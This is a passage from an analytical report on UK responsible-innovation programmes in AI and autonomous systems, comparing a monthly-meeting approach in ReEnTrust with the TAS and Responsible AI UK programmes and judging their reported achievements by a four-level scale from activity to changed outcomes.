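Stahl and colleagues think the research programme, which sits between the project and the university, is best placed to fix this. A programme can define what responsible innovation means in its field and provide matching training. It can also pay for time before a project officially starts and after it ends, maintain relationships with companies and patient groups, and give specialists something like a career. This makes sense for 12-month projects, which end before anyone could put most of this in place. But the researchers worked within such a programme and had no projects outside one for comparison.

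### Monthly meetings inside a project

ReEnTrust, an EPSRC-funded project on why people trust or distrust online algorithms, had more time and its own expert in responsible innovation. *Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application* (Zhao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project applied the framework between 2019 and 2021. Each team named one person to log its work under the framework's four verbs. Once a month, these people discussed their logs for an hour with a project lead who had more than five years' experience of responsible innovation. The project settled on this format after three rounds of trial and error. Zhao and colleagues then recorded and analysed seven of the meetings, with gaps caused partly by the pandemic and staff changes.

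They report two changes to the design of a tool for mediating between users and online platforms. The prototype used an imaginary recruitment website, and a technical researcher with no previous experience of responsible innovation worried that it displayed personal details that recruiters may not legally ask for. After long discussions, the team revised the scenario. Members of the project's advisory group also felt that the prototype, a chatbot, explained what the platform wanted without giving them any options. A researcher passed this on at a monthly meeting, the project lead suggested discussing it at the next full project meeting, and the team dropped the chatbot design.

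A lawyer might have caught the first problem without any framework. The second is better evidence that the meetings were useful, because criticism from outside the project reached the people who could act on it while they were still working on early prototypes. Participants also said the meetings improved communication between disciplines.

But the people who held the meetings also judged them, and they had no similar project without meetings for comparison. They also hadn't set up a formal way to share the results with the rest of the project. At the last recorded meeting, one participant said the effect on the wider team was "quite difficult for us to measure", and wanted each meeting to check whether people had done what they promised at the previous one. A decision log would have dealt with much of this.

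The two studies agree that responsible innovation takes time and that beginners need an experienced guide. Their agreement counts for less than it might, because Portillo and two of her colleagues are authors of both. The differences between the projects are more informative:

- **Contract length.** ReEnTrust had two years, so it could afford three attempts at finding a format. If each attempt took a month, a 12-month project would have used up a quarter of its life.
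- **Timing.** ReEnTrust's members discussed the prototype while they were still designing it. Stahl and colleagues' advice mostly came too late for the projects they were advising.
- **Who does the work.** ReEnTrust's expert belonged to the project, whereas the two shorter projects relied on visitors who had their own research to finish.

The meetings cost little. Four people meeting for an hour a month spend 96 hours on them over two years, plus the time it takes to fill in the logs. The expert costs far more. One of Stahl and colleagues' interviewees suggested having a colleague spend a quarter of their time running such sessions, which over two years comes to six months' salary. Few 12-month projects could pay for even three months.

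A programme could employ the expert and lend them to each project from the proposal stage onwards. The TAS programme did part of this between 2022 and 2024, when it paid for Portillo and colleagues to run sessions for other projects. Portillo reports that sessions with the cards changed the course of some UKRI-funded projects, but does not describe the changes.

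## What the two AI programmes delivered and how outsiders judge them

Reports on research programmes tend to list very different achievements together, such as a conference, a toolkit, a briefing for ministers and a fairer medical test. The four levels below separate them, and the example given for each level is invented.

| Level | What happened | Example | Who can best confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
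| Activity | The project did some work | Researchers hold six workshops with police officers | The project |
| Output | The work produced something that others could use | They publish a checklist for buying facial recognition software | Anyone who can open the checklist |
| Uptake | Somebody outside the project used it | A police force goes through the checklist before buying | The police force |
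| Changed practice or outcome | The user acted differently as a result, or people ended up better or worse off | The force rejects a system, and wrongful stops fall | Someone who compares the force with its own past or with similar forces |

A higher level is not always better, because a ministry can take up bad advice. For responsible innovation, the fourth level should also include changes within the research, such as the online counselling project's decision to drop the data of children under 13.

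### TAS and the evaluation of its fund

UKRI gave the TAS programme £33.9 million from its Strategic Priorities Fund, which spread £831 million over 34 research programmes. EPSRC led TAS, with partners including Innovate UK, the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Transport. According to the technical annex to Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation Final Evaluation* (2026), the money was for a hub and surrounding research groups, called nodes. They would study how to design, check and verify autonomous systems (machines or software, such as delivery robots, that act without a person directing each step) so that people could trust them. The annex describes this as a way to "de-risk this emerging technology", which assumes that the technology should go ahead.

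The programme had finished by the time the evaluators interviewed government officials about it in 2025. UKRI commissioned the evaluation of its own fund. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) draws on publication records, citations, and interviews and surveys that reached more than 280 people in the final phase, including people who had led, joined or advised the programmes and government officials.

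None of the evaluation's six high-level questions is about responsible innovation, because the fund's objectives were to respond to new priorities, bring disciplines together and connect research with the needs of government. Technopolis' conclusion that the fund was good value for money is therefore not a judgement of the AREA framework. Technopolis also did not include TAS among the eight programmes it studied in depth, so TAS appears only briefly in the main report.

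Technopolis scored projects by how varied their team members' earlier publications were, compared with other work in the same fields. A TAS project on responsibility for autonomous systems scored 3.3 times the world average, based on five researchers. Engineers who work with lawyers and social scientists are more likely to notice what they have overlooked, but the score reflects only who was in the team and doesn't measure whether they listened to one another.

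The evaluation's strongest claim for TAS is that information from the TAS Hub helped inform the government's plan for AI in transport. Technopolis bases such examples on interviews with government representatives. The Department for Transport's *Transport Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) only faintly supports the claim. In a passage on responsible technology, it names the Hub in one sentence as an example of academic research and links to UKRI's announcement that TAS projects had launched. The plan also gives the Hub's budget as £33 million, which is roughly what the whole programme received, including its nodes. Its discussion of public attitudes to AI relies on research by the department and another government unit.

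The claim may well be true, since officials can learn a lot from researchers without citing them. It counts as evidence of uptake, but it rests on the word of officials whose departments may have been partners in the programme. It does not show what the plan would have lacked without the Hub.

Another programme in the same fund had firmer evidence. Its centre on modern slavery funded a research project that recommended changes to the official guidance on identifying victims. The government then clarified victims' entitlement to legal aid, in line with the recommendation, a change anyone can check by comparing the old guidance with the new.

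Technopolis also found that policy documents cite the fund's papers more often than other UKRI-funded papers. The fund's papers scored 1.71 and the other UKRI-funded papers 1.20, where 1 is the average for all UK papers. Papers that the fund's researchers published outside the fund in the same period scored 1.51, so most of the fund's advantage over UKRI's average seems to come from choosing researchers who were already good at reaching policymakers. These figures are weak evidence of success for TAS, because they cover the whole fund and stop at papers published in 2022, when TAS was about two years old.

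Technopolis was more critical of how the fund chose its programmes. Applicants had so little time to prepare bids that they tended to submit well-developed ideas that were "looking for a home". Rushed bids also leave little time to ask what a programme is for. Technopolis still thought that UKRI had made a real effort to run a thorough process, and that the second round, which included TAS, was better at identifying what departments needed.

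None of the impact assessments Technopolis reviewed could attribute a social outcome to one of the fund's programmes. Only five of the at least twelve final impact evaluations it had expected were ready by April 2025. Technopolis considers the lack of attributable outcomes normal at this stage, because it expects outcomes to take two to three years to appear after a programme ends. This is a fair defence of TAS for now, but it depends on somebody checking again in a few years, and the 2026 report was the fund's final evaluation.

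### Responsible AI UK's money and people

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) took over people as well as ideas from TAS. Its chief executive, Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, also directs the TAS Hub, according to the *RAi Annual Report 2023 24* (2024). This continuity probably saved the new programme about a year of finding partners, but it also makes the evidence of TAS's legacy harder to interpret. One official told Technopolis that a partnership between the TAS Hub and Good Systems, an American research group, had continued within RAi UK. The partnership is a real legacy, but it is partly the result of the same people continuing their own work.

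The programme, launched in June 2023, is due to run for four years, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* and the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). One of its largest projects, announced in May 2024, is also due to last four years, so it will probably finish after the programme does, unless UKRI extends the programme.

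The £12 million in those two headlines went to five projects. Three large "keystone" projects received £10.5 million of it, according to a press release carried by Publicnow (2024). They were to cover health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. UKRI funded the other two, on how responsible AI can raise productivity and how the public can have more say in the design and use of AI. By 2025, the programme's list of keystone sectors included education and cultural heritage but no longer financial services.

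In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) counts 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy. The numbers come from Researchfish, a database in which grant holders record their own results. "Influence" can mean many things. Technopolis reports that another AI programme counted 80 contributions to policy and practice, of which 37 were public engagement. Much of Responsible AI UK's policy work consists of replies to government consultations on subjects such as copyright and human rights. These replies are outputs, and they influence policy only if the government acts on them.

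### Three keystone projects, from grant to user

**PROBabLE Futures** received nearly £3.5 million to study AI in policing, the courts and probation. Its leader, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, worries about what happens when an uncertain result passes from one part of the system to another. For example, a facial recognition program might report a probable match that a court later treats as fact. The team has produced a checklist for police forces, briefings on past uses of technology, and a collection of studies that used mock trials to test how people handle uncertain AI evidence.

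RAi UK says the project has had "exceptional policy influence" and lists the bodies that received its evidence, including the Ministry of Justice, the College of Policing and a parliamentary committee on human rights. It does not say what any of them did with the evidence, and it names no police force that uses the checklist. By RAi UK's account, then, the project has reached the output level, with an unusually well-placed audience. That is respectable for a project with more than half of its four years left, but it is too early to call its policy influence exceptional.

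**PHAWM** is developing a way for people without technical training to audit AI systems. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads its 31 researchers, who come from seven universities. Its 28 outside partners include Microsoft, Nokia and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The team held workshops with 17 patients, teachers and parents, and with 96 people who work in cultural heritage. By October 2025 it had released a first, open-source version of its software.

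Participants in both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm", so that an audit could record good effects as well as bad ones. The framework's "engage" step is supposed to produce this kind of response. The milder word also carries a risk, because a company under audit might like it for its own reasons. Responsible AI UK reports no completed audit of a system in use, so PHAWM is at the output level too.

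**AdSoLve**, led by Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, tests large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for use in medicine and law. It has the most striking results of the three. According to RAi UK, three NHS trusts piloted its toolkit, which cut "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic tools by 15% and raised clinicians' confidence in AI by 20%.

If these figures are right, they are the programme's best evidence of an outcome. But RAi UK's account of the project gives no method, baseline or sample size, and does not name the diagnostic tools. If, for example, a tool missed 20% of cases in one group of patients and 10% in another, a 15% cut in the gap would reduce it from 10 percentage points to 8.5, which few patients would notice. A rise in clinicians' confidence is good only if the tools are reliable enough to justify it. Until someone publishes the method,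 the pilots are evidence of uptake, but the percentages are unverified.

### Other achievements on the scale

Most of the programme's other projects are much smaller. The table lists selected results from both programmes and the highest level that the reported evidence supports for each.

| Result | Level | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| TAS: information for the transport plan | Uptake | Technopolis, from interviews with officials |
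| TAS: partnership with Good Systems | Activity | Technopolis, from interviews with officials |
| Responsible AI UK: more than 60 "champions" of responsible AI, mostly in NHS organisations | Activity | RAi UK |
| Responsible AI UK: AI handbook posted to every secondary school in Scotland | Output | RAi UK |
| Responsible AI UK: accountability guidance that five police forces are reviewing | Output | RAi UK |
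| Responsible AI UK: international technical standard for AI that imitates empathy | Output | RAi UK |
| Responsible AI UK: eight free online courses on AI and law, with over 56,000 views | Uptake | RAi UK |
| Responsible AI UK: study of robots in public streets, cited by a Swedish transport institute | Uptake | RAi UK |
| Responsible AI UK: teaching framework adopted by the Open Data Institute | Uptake | RAi UK |

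Some of these placements are debatable. A handbook posted to a school may go unread, though the Edinburgh team that wrote it worked with six teachers and trained about 200 more. A course view may last only seconds. The Swedish citation is modest but easy to verify, because it appears in someone else's document. The Open University also adopted the teaching framework, but that does not count as outside uptake because the university led the project.

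Nearly all of RAi UK's case studies end with a passage headed "Achievements and Value Added", and none has one on what went wrong. Annual reports are usually like this, since their readers include the people who decide on the next grant. But none of the case studies describes a team that stopped or abandoned something because of what it had learned, and a programme devoted to responsible innovation could be expected to include at least one.

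They do include some good practice. A Southampton-led project on online learning in Africa used an extended version of AREA and appointed people to monitor every consultation session. It consulted students in Kenya first, then talked to teachers, policymakers and others across the continent before writing its guide. A Swansea team changed its speech recognition toolkit for minority languages in response to users' concerns about privacy and control of their data. The change was to the research itself, although the team is presumably the source for it.

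### Praise from partners, funders and government

Several outsiders praise the programme in its own annual report. James Dracott, EPSRC's deputy director for AI, said a symposium in September 2025 showed the impact of responsible AI research on "driving AI adoption to improve people's lives". EPSRC helps fund the programme, so Dracott is judging his own organisation's investment. His emphasis on adoption also matches that in UKRI's guidance.

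The head of data science at Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free legal and financial advice, said that the law courses would keep its advisers up to date and help protect the people they support. This praise is more useful because advisers who deal with the public have a practical reason to care whether the training is right. But Citizens Advice helped develop the courses, and the comment describes expected benefits rather than results.

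The Department for Transport has given a more independent sign of confidence in Responsible AI UK. It says it will work with the programme, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Open Data Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on methods for assessing the risks of AI in transport. This is a promise of future work. *Transport, Trust & Technology*, which Mittal wrote for Responsible AI UK about the same plan, goes much further and puts the programme "at the heart of this transformation".

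Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also took oral evidence from Sarah Kiden, one of the programme's researchers, in October 2025. Such an invitation reflects a judgement about a researcher's expertise and is weak evidence of whether the £31 million was well spent.

That would take an evaluation of the programme or of the Technology Missions Fund, which pays for much of it. UKRI has published a collection of stories about people and projects the fund supports. Readers can learn from them what a project is for, but not how typical the successes are, because UKRI chose the stories.

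### Companies outside the grants

Both programmes can attach conditions to the research they fund, but they have no such power over companies that build AI without UK public money. In May 2024, the month Responsible AI UK announced its £12 million, the British self-driving company Wayve secured more than $1 billion of investment, according to the Department for Transport. EPSRC's expectations do not apply to such private investment. The legal limits on Wayve's cars will come from the Automated Vehicles Act, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027.

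RAi UK says it has engaged with 236 companies, more than half of the organisations it has worked with. But companies take part voluntarily and can stop when the advice becomes expensive.

The programme tested the framework's ideas inside one company. Marina Jirotka's team at Oxford spent four months with Kainos, which builds digital services for business and government. For eight weeks, managers there used the TAS Hub's cards in their ordinary work with clients and reported on it weekly. The company is now considering a tool based on the findings. No research council could have compelled these managers to use the cards, which makes this one of the programme's more interesting results. But RAi UK goes too far when it says the trial "proves that responsible innovation enhances rather than hinders commercial development". Eight weeks in one willing company, with researchers there to help, cannot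 prove that, and RAi UK gives no figures for cost, delay or sales.

Technical standards could reach less willing companies. Karen Yeung's team at the University of Birmingham has worked with the European bodies that write standards for high-risk AI systems. RAi UK says the team secured draft provisions on fundamental rights in areas such as risk management and data. Companies that sell such systems in the EU will have a commercial reason to follow these provisions, but only if the provisions remain in the published standards.

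Public purchasing could have a similar effect in Britain. According to RAi UK, AdSoLve's toolkit is under consideration for national guidelines on how the NHS buys AI. Companies selling AI to hospitals might then have to pass the toolkit's tests, so the NHS would need to know how the team arrived at its 15%.
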